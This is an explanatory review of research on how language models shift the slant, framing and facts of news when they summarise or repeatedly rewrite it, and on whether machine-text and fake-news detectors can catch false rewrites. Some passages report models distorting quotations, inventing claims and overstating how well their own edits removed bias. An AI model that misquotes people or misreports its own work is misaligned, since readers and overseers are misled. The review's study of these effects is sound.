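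Larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude often framed the news more than the human writers did. This was especially common in political stories, although the humans also framed about 53 per cent of their summaries of those stories. Systems with extra training on this kind of BBC summary framed 8 to 19 percentage points less than their original versions.

These results are compatible with the calming effect that Xia and colleagues found, because a model can frame a story more than a BBC writer would and still less than the full article does. The study's yes-or-no label also doesn't record which side the framing favours, so it can't distinguish amplification from a slant in the opposite direction.

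Pastorino and Moosavi were unusually careful about the jury's mistakes. An expert in framing checked 320 summaries and agreed with 77.8 per cent of the jury's "framed" labels. Of the summaries the jury had called unframed, the expert considered 16.3 per cent framed. The researchers used these figures to correct the rate for each system. If q is the share of summaries that the jury called framed, then

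corrected rate = 0.778 × q + 0.163 × (1 − q)

The correction lowers a jury rate of 70 per cent to 59 per cent and raises one of 30 per cent to 35 per cent, so a gap of 40 points between two systems shrinks to about 25. It assumes that the jury makes the same mistakes about every system, which may not hold if OpenAI's models judge each other's writing differently from the clumsier writing of a small model.

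### Combining several articles

An aggregator may ask a model to combine several reports of one event into a single story. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) tested 13 open models on this kind of summarising, using groups of articles that each included outlets from the left, centre and right. Compared with the source articles, the summaries consistently underrepresented centrist content and overrepresented partisan content.

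This may be compatible with the apparently opposite drift to the centre in summaries of single articles, because a summary can be balanced overall without containing any centrist sentences. If one sentence gives the residents' best argument and another gives the council's, a score for the whole text may be neutral, while a classifier that labels each sentence will place one on each side and none in the centre. Huang and colleagues used a classifier of this second kind for part of their evaluation.

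The labels for the source articles came from the publishers' general reputations, so an even-handed report in a right-leaning newspaper counted as right-leaning. This labelling may explain some of the missing centrist content. The order in which the models received the articles made no significant difference. Medium-sized models mostly did better than the largest ones from the same company, so a bigger model doesn't reliably produce a fairer summary.

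### Writing with less to go on

A model can add more of its own slant when it gets only fragments of a story. In Yoo and Shin (2025), *Fair or Framed?*, seven models wrote news articles from ten short interview statements. The mix ranged from nine left-wing statements and one right-wing to the reverse, and the researchers collected 10,850 articles on 31 topics. Because the models were not rewriting existing articles, there was no source article to compare with, but the researchers could check each quotation against the original statement.

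Even when the statements were evenly split, an average of only 11 per cent of the articles were neutral. That figure is weak evidence about ordinary news writing, because the instruction described the model as a journalist with no obligation to be neutral.

To measure each model's own slant, Yoo and Shin took the share of its articles that leaned left when left-wing speakers were in the minority, and subtracted the share that leaned right when right-wing speakers were in the minority. The difference was 0.254 for a version of DeepSeek-R1, a clear leftward slant, and −0.008 for GPT-4o, which is practically none.

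When the researchers asked GPT-4o to pick between pairs of opposing statements, it chose the left-wing one 98 per cent of the time, but 47 per cent of its articles in the news task leaned right. A model's answers to political questions are evidently a poor guide to how it will write a news story.

More seriously, the rewrites had speakers expressing the opposite political view in 33 to 38 per cent of quotations, although the models were instructed not to distort what people had said. GPT-4o scored the rewrites, although it was also one of the models tested. Two people agreed with its scores almost perfectly, but they checked only 150 articles, all by one model and about immigration.

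The rate is probably much lower when a model rewrites a finished article. Yoo and Shin's models had to match ten names to ten shuffled statements, which made it easy to credit someone with another person's opinion. In a news article, the speaker's name usually appears next to the quotation. But even a rare reversal matters, because it changes both the slant and the facts.

The older evidence on gender and race also comes from generation rather than rewriting. Fang and colleagues (2024) gave seven models headlines from the New York Times and Reuters and compared the resulting articles with the originals. They found substantial gender and racial bias, including discrimination against women and Black people, according to *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025). A model given only a headline must invent most of the people in the story, so it must draw on associations from its training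 data. A full article already includes the people, so bias in a rewrite is more likely to affect who gets named, quoted or cut.

A model may also have been trained on the original article and memorized part of it, which would make its version look more faithful than it otherwise would. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (2023) avoids this problem by using only New York Times articles published after the release of the models it tests.

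Few studies seem to have asked a model to rewrite a whole article at full length without giving it instructions about slant, which is how Reach's journalists use Guten. A full-length rewrite has room to keep loaded words that a summary would cut, so it may well preserve more of the source's slant than the browser summaries did.

### When weakening the slant is a loss

A summary can be calmer than the original report without being fairer. In *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025) studied moral framing, meaning language that presents something as right or wrong. In one of their examples, a report quotes campaign groups fiercely condemning an American climate plan. A summary might say only that the groups criticised the plan, which is accurate but leaves out how strongly they felt.

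The researchers had three models summarise 60 articles in up to 200 words and compared the summaries with the sources. Human annotators had already marked the morally loaded words, about 24 per article in the wider collection, counting repeats. An ordinary summary kept five or six different marked words. When the researchers gave the models the annotators' list and asked them to preserve those words, the summaries kept about ten.

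Any summary drops words, so the low count alone doesn't prove that the moral framing disappeared. Readers who compared the ordinary summaries with the articles rated them 3.15 out of 5 on average for preserving that framing. The summaries written with the list scored 3.33, a statistically significant but small improvement.

Losing this language can favour one side. Suppose a Millbrook resident called the library closure "a betrayal of every child on this street", while the council spoke only of savings. A model that removed strong language from both sides would leave the council's case intact but reduce the resident's to "some opposed the plan". The rewrite might score as less slanted even though it had dropped most of the resident's moral argument.

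### How reliable are the scores?

Most of these results depend on a model's judgement of how far a text leans. Kennedy and colleagues tested nine models on 12,000 articles, labelled left, centre or right in equal numbers. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with the labels 48 per cent of the time. Ministral 3 agreed 33.5 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing. The labels are also crude, so a model may sometimes be right when it disagrees with them.

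Stronger slants are easier to detect. When Kennedy and colleagues asked Grok 4 for left-wing summaries, the scorer classified 95 per cent of them correctly. Ordinary news is harder to classify, and some of it has no detectable politics. In *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media* (2026), three models classified a Guardian item about a Russian Sami man smoking fish, two as left-wing and one as centrist.

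GPT-5.2, which scored the browser summaries, did better. It agreed with a human annotator on 80 per cent of 100 texts, about as often as two annotators agreed with each other. Most of its disagreements were by one point on the scale, but these matter here because a change from "left" to "neutral" is also only one point.

Random scoring mistakes can look like weakening. Most of the articles in that study were neutral. If the scorer wrongly marks a neutral article as slanted, it will probably mark the summary correctly, and the pair then counts as a reduction in slant. A 5 per cent error rate across about 8,400 neutral articles would create some 420 false reductions for each browser, or a quarter of all reductions. The error rate is unlikely to be much higher, because the scorer found a slant in only 5.3 per cent of the summaries of neutral articles. Such mistakes therefore probably explain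 some of the weakening but not most of it.

A scorer that leans to one side can correctly measure how far a rewrite shifts an article but still show the wrong effect on its slant. Trhlik and Stenetorp found that language models also showed political bias when they classified articles. Suppose a scorer places every text 0.3 too far left, on a scale where negative numbers are left-wing. A right-leaning article at 0.2 and its rewrite at 0.1 would score −0.1 and −0.2. The scorer would correctly find a shift of 0.1 to the left, but a weakened right-wing slant would look like an amplified left-wing one.

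Scorers may also respond to the name of the outlet. According to *Media Source Matters More Than Content* (2025), language models struggle to infer political leaning from a news text alone but recognise an outlet's leaning almost perfectly from its name. *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' judgments consistently follow the known politics of the outlet. If an article mentions Fox News and its summary doesn't, the score could fall even if the summary is just as slanted. Researchers can prevent this by removing outlet names before scoring.

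Length may have a similar effect. Pastorino and Moosavi found that the texts their jury labelled as framed averaged 147 words, while the others averaged 83, although the correlation was weak. A shorter text gives the scorer less evidence of slant, so some summaries may look neutral only because they are short. Scoring a human-written summary of the same length would show how much of the change comes from the shortening.

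Consistent scores aren't necessarily accurate. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reports that 86.25 per cent of scores did not change when researchers removed the definition of neutrality from the scoring instructions. The models evidently already applied a fairly stable standard of neutrality, but that standard could be wrong. Having a model score its own edits is riskier still. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) found that models overestimated how well their edits had removed bias from the news.

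To test models as scorers of slant, Liu deliberately slanted 60 articles by changing the evaluative words, the grammatical actors or the order of the facts. Three recent models then tried to identify what had changed and whom the change favoured. Two of them got both right in about 13 per cent of cases, and the third, Kimi, did so in 31 per cent. But Kimi also found a problem in 75 per cent of the articles that Liu had left unchanged.

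All three models were best at detecting loaded words and much worse at detecting a change of actor or order. A rewrite of the Millbrook story that replaces "axe" with "close" but still opens with the 60 residents could therefore get a neutral score while keeping much of the original slant.

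## What happens to bias when rewrites are rewritten or used for training?

A bias too small to notice in one rewrite can still matter if the process repeats. One website may rewrite an agency story, a second may rewrite the first site's version, and so on, while the model stays the same. Or a company may train its next model on a collection of rewrites, which changes the model itself. Experiments have found consistent drift in the first case and growing bias in the second, but most of them excluded the new human writing that keeps appearing on the web.

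### One story, many rewrites

The invented rule for the library story, s(y) = 0.15 + 0.7 × s(x), shows how repeated rewriting can work. Applied again and again to an article that favours the council by 0.2, it gives 0.29, then 0.353, then 0.397, and the sequence approaches 0.5. For an article that starts at s₀, the slant after n rewrites is

sₙ = 0.5 + 0.7ⁿ × (s₀ − 0.5)

| Source article | First rewrite | Second | Third | Tenth |
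|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −0.41 | −0.137 | 0.054 | 0.463 |
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.255 | 0.329 | 0.486 |
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.353 | 0.397 | 0.492 |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.647 | 0.603 | 0.508 |

The top row shows how testing only a single rewrite can mislead. A researcher who checked only the first or second rewrite would correctly report a weaker slant towards the residents, but the third favours the council. By the tenth, all four stories have almost the same slant, whichever side their sources favoured.

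Even a small bias can build up over repeated rewrites. Suppose a model adds a slant of 0.03 with each rewrite and keeps 90 per cent of any slant already there. Few tests would detect a slant of 0.03, but over many rewrites the slant approaches 0.03 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 0.3, and an article that starts out even-handed gets about halfway there in seven.

### Why the model's expectations win

*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren et al., 2024) explains this kind of drift with *iterated learning*, a theory from research on human culture. A learner fills the gaps in incomplete evidence with what they already expected, then passes the result to another learner, who does the same. Each learner adds their own expectations, while the original evidence enters the chain only once. The information therefore ends up mirroring the minds of the learners, as *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) describes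 it.

The theory assumes that each learner follows Bayes' rule:

P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) × P(h)

Here d is the text the learner receives and h is one way of reading it. The *prior*, P(h), is how likely the learner thought that reading was before seeing the text.

Suppose a model expects 60 per cent of library closures to be budget stories and 40 per cent to be stories of community loss. Budget stories open with the saving 80 per cent of the time, and loss stories open with the residents 80 per cent of the time. The model sees only the opening, chooses a reading with the probability that Bayes' rule gives, and writes a new opening to match. If p is the probability that the current version is a budget story, the probability for the next version is about

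0.39 + 0.35 × p

A story that was originally about loss has a 39 per cent chance of being a budget story after one rewrite, 53 per cent after two and 57 per cent after three. These figures follow another straight-line rule and approach 60 per cent, the model's prior, which is the probability it assigns to a budget story before it is given any text.

A chain of rewrites can also become more skewed than the prior if the model always picks the most likely reading. With a prior of 85 per cent for budget stories, even a story that opens with the residents is probably a budget story, so the model rewrites every story as one.

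Ren and colleagues report that experiments with several language models support the theory's predictions. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) are more cautious about the theory in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, because language models may not have priors the way people do. The example also exaggerates the pull, since a model that reads a whole article has much more evidence than one that sees only the opening. If the theory is right, drift should be weakest when the instruction leaves the model little to fill in.

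### Telephone games

Psychologists have long studied how a story changes as it passes along a chain of people. In 2023, Acerbi and Stubbersfield replaced the people with a language model. According to Perez and colleagues, these chains showed biases similar to people's, including ones involving gender stereotypes, threats and social information, and often favoured negative information over positive. A news story rewritten repeatedly might therefore keep details that fit a stereotype and lose others.

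Perez and colleagues ran longer chains, in which six models each processed 20 human-written texts 50 times. The instruction was to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. The researchers then fitted a straight line to the starting and final values:

final value = I + s × starting value

This is the library rule applied to a whole chain, and the pull towards the resting point has strength 1 − s. Every combination of model, instruction and measure had a resting point. As the theory predicts, the pull was weakest for rephrasing, the closest of the three instructions to ordinary newsroom use. It was strongest for continuing a text.

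These strengths cover 50 steps, so they can make the effect look larger than it is. A strength of 0.5 would mean that each step removed about 1.4 per cent of the remaining distance to the resting point, compared with 30 per cent in the library example. The study also measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, but not political slant. Its most useful warning for newsrooms may be that testing a single step can mislead them when they choose a model. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B looked less toxic than Llama 3 8B after one step, but Llama was much less toxic after nine.

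For *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) wrote a 195-word news story about a city spending $4.7 million to renovate three libraries. They passed it along a chain of 100 copies of Gemini 3.0 Flash, telling each copy to share the important parts with the next, and ran the chain 100 times. On average, about nine of the 26 details they tracked survived. Most of the losses came in the first 20 steps, and the text shrank to about 50 words.

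The losses probably favoured the council. The library director's case for the plan included quantities, such as 35 new jobs, and quantities mostly survived. A councilman who voted against the plan relied on a claim about the timetable, a hedged forecast, a quotation and a percentage. Most details of these kinds disappeared, usually within a few steps. The experiment counted details and did not score slant, but a short text that keeps the announcement and drops the objection favours the council more than the original did.

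Ghafouri and Ferrara also tested ten texts about artificial sweeteners that made the same claims with different degrees of certainty, from 2.4 to 7.2 on a ten-point scale. After 100 steps, all ten were close to 4.4, as the cautious texts had become more certain and the others less so. The straight-line rule predicts this for texts that start on either side of a resting point.

A balanced text about data privacy lost more. It began with three points of view, and on average fewer than one remained, although the final versions rarely argued openly for a position. When a text contained competing political arguments, rewriting kept the strong ones and dropped weaker but valid ones. People who read the final versions found them more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts and saw less balance.

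The instruction explains some of this loss, because a model told to share only "the important parts" will write a summary. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) instead told models to rephrase 30 BBC articles 100 times while preserving their full meaning. The articles still lost facts steadily, with no clear end point, and lost them faster when several models took turns.

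Repeated translation can do more visible damage. In one of Mohamed and colleagues' chains, a model translated a story from English into Thai and back 100 times. In the original story, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a £50,000 car. In the final version, a small car received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock. Chains through French lost facts much more slowly. The models all had only seven to nine billion parameters, so current commercial models would probably make fewer such mistakes.

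Stricter instructions reduced the damage, and so did a lower temperature. With the temperature near zero, accuracy in the French chain fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. This is compatible with the earlier calculation, in which a low temperature made the most common framing even more common. The first rewrite may move a story to that framing, and later rewrites may keep it there.

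*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports a similar decline in accuracy when GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 BuzzFeed news articles in different styles. The report suggests such chains can amplify biases as well as errors. But the test consisted of factual questions about each article, and a wrong answer doesn't show which side the story favours. Overall, the chain experiments are good evidence that repeated rewriting shifts text in a consistent direction, but they provide little evidence of whether that direction is left or right.

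### Training a model on its own news

Iterated learning can also describe models trained on machine-written text. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), each new model is the next learner, and its built-in tendencies act as the prior. Each generation passed on 50,000 passages, far more than a person receives in a typical experiment. This larger amount of text slowed the growth of bias but did not stop it.

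*Model collapse* is the decline that occurs when models train repeatedly on text from earlier models. Rare patterns disappear first, and eventually the text can become repetitive or incoherent. The main cause is sampling error. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using an unusual framing each time it writes about a library closure, and the next model trains on 1,000 of these stories. There is a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that the next model gets no example of that framing.

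Bias can grow without any sampling error. In the earlier example, 60 per cent of the closures in a corpus were budget stories, and a temperature of 0.5 raised the share to 69 per cent in the model's output. If a second model learns that 69 per cent share exactly and writes at the same temperature, 84 per cent of its closures will be budget stories. A third model, trained on the second's output and writing at the same temperature, will reach 96 per cent.

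In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) also found in statistical simulations that bias can grow without sampling error. To test for political bias, they then trained GPT-2 on real American news articles and, for ten further cycles, on news text it had generated. A classifier labelled the political leaning of each generation's articles.

According to the study's preprint (Wang and colleagues, 2024), 46.8 per cent of GPT-2's articles leaned right before any of this training. The share rose to 53.7 per cent after the first training and later peaked at 67.6 per cent. In one example, the source was an NBC News article about how difficult it would be for Donald Trump to soften a hard line on immigration. By the fourth generation, the model's version included the line "he is not a politician, he is a man of action".

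The example also shows a weakness in the experiment. The model had already replaced "undocumented immigrants" with "illegal immigrants" when it had been trained only on real articles. That version also repeated whole sentences over and over, and by the tenth generation the text was largely incoherent. A classifier can still assign such text a political label, but the label may depend on a few repeated phrases.

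Wang and colleagues tried three remedies. Training longer, so that the model fitted its data more closely, helped only in the early generations and made the writing worse. Mixing in a random 10 per cent of the real articles at each cycle and keeping all the earlier training data each worked much better. With either method, about 42 per cent of the tenth generation's articles leaned right, and the writing didn't collapse.

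The abstract of the published version is less optimistic, stating that bias amplification persists even when model collapse is under control. A second experiment in the revised preprint explains the change. The researchers began with 1,518 articles labelled centrist and again mixed in 10 per cent real articles. The text didn't collapse, but the share of centrist output rose from 72.9 to 88.2 per cent over ten generations.

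Whether this counts as amplification depends on the baseline. The tenth generation was more centrist than the first, but still less uniformly centrist than the original articles, which were all labeled centrist. The result shows that adding real articles limits bias only if those articles are balanced. A publisher with a one-sided archive would mix the same slant back in every cycle.

Wang and colleagues also argue that bias and collapse have different mechanisms inside the model. Of GPT-2's 9,216 neurons, 3,243 had weights that correlated with the bias, 1,033 had weights that correlated with text quality, and 389 were in both groups. Two unrelated groups of these sizes would share about 364 neurons by chance, so the small overlap fits the argument. The correlations are weaker evidence that those neurons caused the bias, because the weights and the bias both changed over the same generations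 and could correlate without one causing the other.

### A gender gap that grew first

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin studied gender bias in a similar loop in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), using professional biographies instead of news. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on 27,752 human-written biographies, split evenly across 28 professions. They then ran five cycles in which the model wrote new biographies and was trained on them.

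To measure bias, the researchers gave the model real biographies and had it choose between two professions, such as nurse and physician. They compared how often it recognised the right profession for men and for women:

gap = average over all professions of (accuracy for men − accuracy for women)²

A larger gap means more unequal treatment. The table compares the gap with the model's percentage score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In one version of the experiment, the model continued the openings of real biographies. In the other, it was given three real examples and wrote new biographies.

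| Cycles on its own text | Gap, real openings | MMLU, real openings | Gap, from examples | MMLU, from examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.18 | 42.14 | 13.18 | 42.14 |
| 1 | 15.84 | 41.97 | 16.36 | 40.55 |
| 2 | 15.37 | 39.54 | 18.82 | 38.80 |
| 3 | 15.90 | 35.54 | 15.64 | 29.23 |
| 4 | 20.37 | 33.82 | 13.93 | 26.85 |
| 5 | 19.38 | 32.08 | 13.45 | 24.63 |

With real openings, the gap grew by a fifth in the first cycle while the general score hardly changed. Proskurina and colleagues call this early rise in bias *fairness collapse*. A company that tested only its model's general ability after that cycle would have missed the increase.

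The other version is harder to describe as amplification. The gap rose for two cycles and then fell almost to where it began, while the MMLU score dropped to about the level of guessing. The model may have become too bad at the task for its biases to show clearly.

The researchers also ran the loop with a fresh copy of the model in each cycle, so that only the text carried over. With real openings, the gap rose to 17.51 after the first cycle and was 17.92 after the fifth. That looks more like a one-time effect of training on machine-written text than a bias that keeps growing with each cycle. Bias grew further when the same model continued training on its own output.

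The study is a reason to check news models for the same problem, but it doesn't show that they have it, because recognising someone's profession is a different task from rewriting a report. If a news model developed stronger associations of this kind, they would matter most where the source omits a detail, such as the gender of an unnamed nurse.

### A web that isn't closed

In these experiments, the models had little or no fresh reporting to correct them. The library rule gives a rough idea of how much difference that makes. Let m be the share of articles that are rewrites of earlier ones, and suppose that all the others are new, even-handed articles by people. The average slant S then settles where

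S = m × (0.15 + 0.7 × S), so S = 0.15m ÷ (1 − 0.7m)

| Share of articles that are rewrites | Average slant |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.12 |
| 75% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.36 |
| 100% | 0.50 |

About a quarter of web pages contained AI text in August 2026, and many of those pages weren't rewrites of news. If the rule were right, assuming a closed loop would overstate the slant of such a web about tenfold. The calculation assumes that human writers absorb no slant from the rewrites they read, which makes it too optimistic. It also assumes that every model leans the same way, which makes it too pessimistic, because opposite leanings would partly cancel out.

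Long chains of rewrites should also be rare on the open web. If a quarter of all articles were rewrites and software picked its sources at random, one rewrite in 16 would come after at least two earlier rewrites, and about one in a million would come after at least ten. Laboratory chains of 50 or 100 steps show where a model's rewrites eventually settle, but most news stories would be rewritten too few times to get near that point.

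More rewriting would change this quickly. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) describes a simulation in which AI imitations replaced half of all articles in every round. By the third round, about half the articles were rewrites of rewrites, or further removed. The study also found that imitation can make a collection of news more varied in meaning, so drift in individual chains doesn't have to make all news alike.

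*When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) came closer to real conditions by adding new outside material throughout the process. Four recent models wrote short articles from a mix of accurate and inaccurate accounts over five rounds. From the third round on, Liu ran two versions of the process for every model. In one, the inputs included the model's own previous articles, and in the other, more outside material took their place. Liu then checked whether the final articles contained a specific false claim and whether they endorsed it.

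With recycled articles, 92 of the 96 final articles contained the complete false claim, compared with 85 without them. Only 14 endorsed it, compared with 22, so a test that checked only for endorsement would have shown an improvement. The models often turned an assertion into a report of what other people were saying, which sounds more careful but still gives the next writer every detail of the false claim.

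The effect was small and uneven. One model, Kimi, accounted for six of the seven additional articles with the false claim. The outside material also contained three false accounts for every accurate one, so most articles would have included the false claim anyway. When Liu removed the false details from recycled articles, later articles repeated them about as often as before, because the outside material still contained them. When a system takes in outside news, the quality of that news may therefore matter more than the recycling.

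Some parts of the news business are much less open than the web as a whole. CopyCop's sites cite and recycle one another, and newspaper groups such as Reach have tools for passing stories between titles. Repeated rewriting is more likely to cause noticeable drift within these groups of sites, especially if every site uses the same model and instruction.

Results from small models trained on their own text are harder to apply to commercial models. Wang and colleagues and Proskurina and colleagues both caution that larger models may behave differently. Companies can also filter their training data or keep enough human writing in it to limit collapse. A publisher that fine-tunes a model on its own archive after years of AI rewriting would be closer to the experimental conditions. It could avoid most of the feedback loop by training only on its reporters' original copy, if it has kept that copy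 separate from the rewrites.

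## Can software or readers recognise a rewritten false story?

Software and some people can often identify full-length articles written by a model, but this doesn't help much in deciding whether an article is true. Checking the evidence, the source article or the website is more promising, though each check works only for some stories.

### Machine-written doesn't mean false

A *machine-text detector* is meant to distinguish model-written text from human-written text, whether or not the text is true. A *fake-news detector* is meant to distinguish false stories from true ones. There are therefore four kinds of story, since both people and models can write true or false ones.

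| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | The original report on the Millbrook library | A resident's made-up story about the council |
| Written by a model | The faithful paraphrase | The version with the invented pay rise |

Even a perfect detector of machine-written text can't separate false stories from true ones. Suppose an aggregator receives 1,000 stories. People wrote 650 of them, and language models rewrote the other 350, of which 300 are true and 50 are false. The detector flags all 350 rewrites, but only about 14 per cent of those are false. If the aggregator deleted every flagged story, it would remove six true stories for every false one. If 50 of the human-written stories were also false, it would still publish half of all the false stories.

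In real collections, a flag can be even weaker evidence that a story is false. The detectors that Macko and colleagues used flagged real election articles almost as often as fake ones, so a flag multiplied the odds that an article was fake by only about 1.25. If one story in ten is false, such a flag raises the probability from 10 to about 12 per cent. Some of the flags were probably false alarms, which pull the multiplier towards 1.

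If a machine wrote an article, that can still be a reason to check it for careless mistakes. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, found made-up claims in 41 per cent of the newspaper articles that a detector called Pangram had labelled AI-generated. These articles were 8.2 times as likely to contain such claims as articles labelled human. Some of the researchers come from the company that makes Pangram. But these were ordinary newspapers, and a detail that a model made up and an editor missed is a different problem from a deliberate lie.

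Some fact-checking tools already display the probability that a model wrote a text. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes one that sorts sentences into four groups, from "highly likely human" to "highly likely machine generated". The paper says the classifier is meant to detect only machine text with a malicious purpose, not translation or grammar correction. It is hard to see how a classifier could identify purpose, since the same sentence can be an honest error on one site and a lie on another.

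### What machine-text detectors measure

Short texts are especially difficult for these detectors. *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) tested detectors on 3,000 sets of social media posts about disasters. Each set contained a person's post, a proofread copy of it, a factual post written by a model and a more emotional version of that post. The study measured performance by *AUROC*, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine-written post a higher machine score than a randomly chosen human one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and 14 detector set-ups scored between 0.402 and 0.517.

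Another detector scored 0.817 after extra training on posts about other disasters. However, a simple classifier that used only seven surface features, such as hashtags, web links and length, scored 0.784 at telling the original human posts from the model's factual ones. When the researchers evened out such features, the trained detector's score on that comparison fell from 0.733 to 0.594. It had apparently relied more on surface features than on other signs of who or what wrote the posts.

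Formatting can affect detection in longer texts too. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian texts, found that changing the formatting could reverse a detector's decision even when the words stayed the same. A news site could therefore get different verdicts on the same articles after changing its page template.

Low rates of detected AI text are hard to interpret because the detections could all be false alarms. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) estimates that ChatGPT rewrote or revised about 2.5 per cent of the stories in three Turkish outlets over four years, with no clear trend. A classifier that consistently flagged 2.5 per cent of human-written stories by mistake would give the same result if nobody at those outlets had used a model.

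### Detectors that learned a style

Fake-news detectors are often trained on collections in which the true stories come from reputable outlets and the false ones from unreliable outlets. A detector can easily score well on such a collection by associating a sensational tone with falsehood and a sober tone with truth. It then fails on false stories written soberly and true stories written sensationally, and a language model can change a story's tone in seconds.

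*Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (Wu, Guo and Hooi, 2024) measured how much an article's style affects fake news detectors. The researchers used a language model to restyle false articles as mainstream reporting and true ones as tabloid stories. The articles came from the test collections PolitiFact, GossipCop (celebrity news) and LUN (Labeled Unreliable News). The researchers then compared thirteen detectors' F1 scores on the original and restyled articles. An F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms into one number out of 100.

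Every detector did worse, by 2.6 to 38.3 points. The ten trained for the task lost at most 6 points on GossipCop but between 13 and 32 on LUN. The other three, general language models that answered a question about each article, had the largest losses on PolitiFact and GossipCop. The wide range suggests that detectors can rely on style much more in some collections than in others.

Plain paraphrasing harms detection less. Das and Dodge (2025), in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, tested 17 detectors on texts that three models had paraphrased. On about 10,500 items about COVID-19, every detector's F1 score fell, by 0.8 to 4.8 points for paraphrases by a GPT model and by 3.1 to 6.8 points for those by Pegasus, an older model. Pegasus also preserved meaning the least well of the three, so some of its paraphrases may no longer have made the claim that the fact-checkers had labelled.

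According to the study's abstract, detectors struggle more with paraphrased fake news than with human-written fake news. The results for the study's second collection, LIAR, don't support this. LIAR contains 12,800 statements by politicians, each with one of six labels from true to "pants-fire". Several detectors did better on the paraphrases than on the originals, though none did well on either. The highest accuracy on the original statements was 27 per cent, compared with about 17 per cent for random guessing.

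### Confident and wrong

A detector that is wrong but unsure can pass the article to a person. A detector that is wrong and sure probably won't. Researchers therefore also examine a detector's *calibration*, which is how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Of all the verdicts that a well-calibrated detector gives with 80 per cent confidence, 80 per cent are right. A common measure sorts the verdicts into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

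calibration error = sum over groups of (share of verdicts in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, used this measure on three small open models, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The models judged articles from the same three collections without training for the task. The Llama model classified 87 per cent of the original LUN articles correctly, with a calibration error of 0.016. When the articles were rewritten in misleading styles, its accuracy fell to about 49 per cent and its calibration error rose to about 0.34.

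Across all the models and collections, accuracy fell to between 56 and 69 per cent of its original level. The most damaging set of articles pushed it to between 31 and 41 per cent, which is worse than tossing a coin. The researchers had restyled the false articles to imitate respected newspapers and broadcasters and the true ones to imitate tabloids, so a detector that relies on style will tend to reverse its answers.

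It also makes the result a poor estimate of how many false stories would escape detection. Singh and colleagues didn't report errors separately for true and false articles, so the collapse may come largely from errors on true stories rewritten in a tabloid style, which a propagandist has little reason to produce. When the researchers gave true and false articles the same style, a neutral rewrite barely changed the calibration. Sensational and emotional rewrites did most of the harm, perhaps because they made everything look fake. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that such odd text might lower the models' performance at any task, but they didn't test this.

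### True stories that look false

The same tendency can lead detectors to label a faithful rewrite as false. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) trained ten detectors on true and false stories by people and false stories by ChatGPT. On the larger of two collections, which was about celebrities, the detectors recognised at least 98 per cent of ChatGPT's false stories but only 56 to 78 per cent of those written by people.

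The researchers then had ChatGPT paraphrase true stories. The detectors had correctly classified 80 to 93 per cent of human-written true stories, but only 24 to 58 per cent of the paraphrased ones. Detectors like these would label roughly 125 to 230 of the 300 true rewrites in the invented case above as false.

Most of this comes from the training data. Every machine-written story in them was false, so a detector could treat machine style as proof of falsehood without making mistakes in training. When Su and colleagues added paraphrased true stories to the training data, accuracy on such stories rose to between 89 and 95 per cent. Accuracy on false stories written by people also rose, by 6 to 13 percentage points. The bias is therefore avoidable, but a publisher who buys a detector can't easily tell what its makers trained it on.

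Wu and colleagues propose a related remedy called SheepDog. For each training article, a language model writes one version that sounds reliable and one that sounds unreliable, and the training penalises the detector if its verdict changes with the style. This should make the detector harder to mislead. But even a detector that ignores style relies only on the text, and nothing in the text of the Millbrook rewrite shows that the pay rise is invented.

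### Can readers tell?

Most readers can't tell whether a model wrote an article. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such tests, lists several in which even professionals scored at or near chance. In one, 63 university lecturers recognised 57 per cent of AI-written academic texts and 64 per cent of human ones.

Frequent use of language models for writing seems to make people much better at recognising machine-written articles. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, compared four people who rarely or never used the models for writing and five who often did. In the first test, the four inexperienced people recognised 57 per cent of machine-written articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, though they were confident in their answers. The five experienced people recognised 93 per cent and wrongly flagged about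 4 per cent. Over 300 articles, a majority vote among the five was wrong only once. The best automatic detector, Pangram, did about as well.

The researchers recruited four of the five for their similarity to an early participant who had done extremely well, so the group wasn't a random sample of people who use chatbots for writing. Individually, they were also less reliable than their combined vote, and one recognised only 5 of 30 articles by o1-pro, a model that was new at the time. Many of their clues were favourite words of the models of 2024, such as "vibrant" and "crucial", so readers may need to keep learning new ones. The models had written each article from a headline and subheading, and a close paraphrase of a reporter's full article would probably be harder to recognise.

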